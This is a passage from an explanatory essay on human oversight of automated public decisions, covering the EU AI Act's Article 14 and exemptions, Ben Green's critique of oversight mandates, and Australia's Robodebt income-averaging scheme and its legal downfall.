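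A time record or a written reason takes more work than a quota for overruling the AI, but it is better evidence that someone thought about the claim. If an office sets a quota to prove its independence and the AI is more accurate than its staff, most overrides made to meet the quota will be mistakes, and claimants will be harmed for the sake of the office's legal security.

Other laws make a similar distinction. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in making it. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and their duties on automated decisions start to apply to businesses in January 2027. Human involvement counts under these regulations only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information,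 and has the authority to change the decision.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk uses include assessing claims for essential public benefits and scoring people's credit. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, the act requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, which resembles the procedures that keep people's judgments independent.

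The act exempts a system from these duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment, or improves the result of work a person has already completed, and does not profile individuals. A tool that fetches records or polishes an officer's finished ruling might qualify. These exemptions broadly follow the evidence, since help with an early stage, or after a person has decided, leaves more room for judgment than a recommendation at the start. The exemption for preparatory work is riskier, because a summary that leaves out important pages can determine the outcome of a claim before anyone considers it.

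Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet offer much protection. Most of the act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. On that timetable, a European benefits office in late 2026 must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but does not have to comply with Article 14 for another year. The act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

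Awareness is also a modest requirement. Warnings about AI error helped only somewhat in the experiments, and an officer can know about automation bias and still have only 2.4 minutes for each file. The act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether "support" includes enough time to read the file may matter more than anything in Article 14 about psychology.

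### Can a human check make a bad system worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Green also argued that the policies nevertheless make flawed systems look acceptable. A government that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who gets bail or benefits can say that the algorithm only advises and that an official has the final word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official, who had little power over the system's design.

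If Green is right, an ineffective check is worse than none, because it removes a reason to refuse the system. Suppose a legislature would reject an AI that wrongly denies 10% of sound claims, but accepts it once the agency promises human review. If the reviewers catch only a tenth of those mistakes, the system still wrongly denies 9% of sound claims.

Green's remedy is to require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public and its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

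One reply is that his second objection depends on what governments would do without oversight rules, and they might simply automate. The US system that grants death benefits to veterans' survivors decides most cases without a person, and its errors lasted for years. Even weak oversight leaves a named official whom a claimant can question. Some forms of oversight are also stronger than others. Calling in a second person to settle disagreements between a person and an AI beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, so a law could require arrangements that have passed a test rather than only requiring that a human be present.

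Green could accept most of this, since he asks for such tests. The remaining disagreement is about what to do until systems are tested. Good trials of oversight take months and agencies rarely run them, so a rule that forbids untested systems would delay useful ones as well as harmful ones. The delay seems justified for decisions that can take away someone's income, but it is harder to defend for a tool that only fetches medical records.

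### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human judgment from a process and then ignores the people who notice its mistakes. The scheme, which began on a large scale in 2016, looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It used no machine learning. A computer divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the government demanded repayment.

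Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the computer assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the computer concludes that the government overpaid her by

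13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850.

She owes nothing. People with irregular work are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method worked worst for the group it examined.

Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find payslips, some of them years old, and prove the computer wrong. The number of cases rose from roughly 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Many people paid because they could not find the records or assumed the government must be right.

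Many people recognised the fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. Recipients shared their stories online and in the press from late 2016. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in early 2017. That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. An appeal by the government would have led to a ruling with wider force, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each recipient's successful appeal therefore cancelled only that person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else.

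Court challenges ended the scheme. Legal aid lawyers brought test cases in 2019, and that November the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. It stopped relying on averaging alone and later agreed to refunds. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal.

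Robodebt supports the case for human judgment in one respect, because an officer with a payslip could see within minutes that the averaged figure was wrong, and the old process would have caught many of the errors one at a time. But it also shows that a person's judgment does little for a society if nobody acts on it. Taylor and Carney both judged correctly in 2017, yet the government went on raising debts for more than two years. Limited human attention was not the obstacle either, because the fault was so common that checking a few dozen random files would have exposed it.

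The royal commission recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions in plain language, open them to independent experts, and consider creating a body to monitor and audit the decisions. These measures check the rule rather than the single case, and Article 22 provides few such checks. Another safeguard would cost almost nothing. When a tribunal finds a fault that could affect other people, the agency would have to either appeal or search its files for everyone in the same position.
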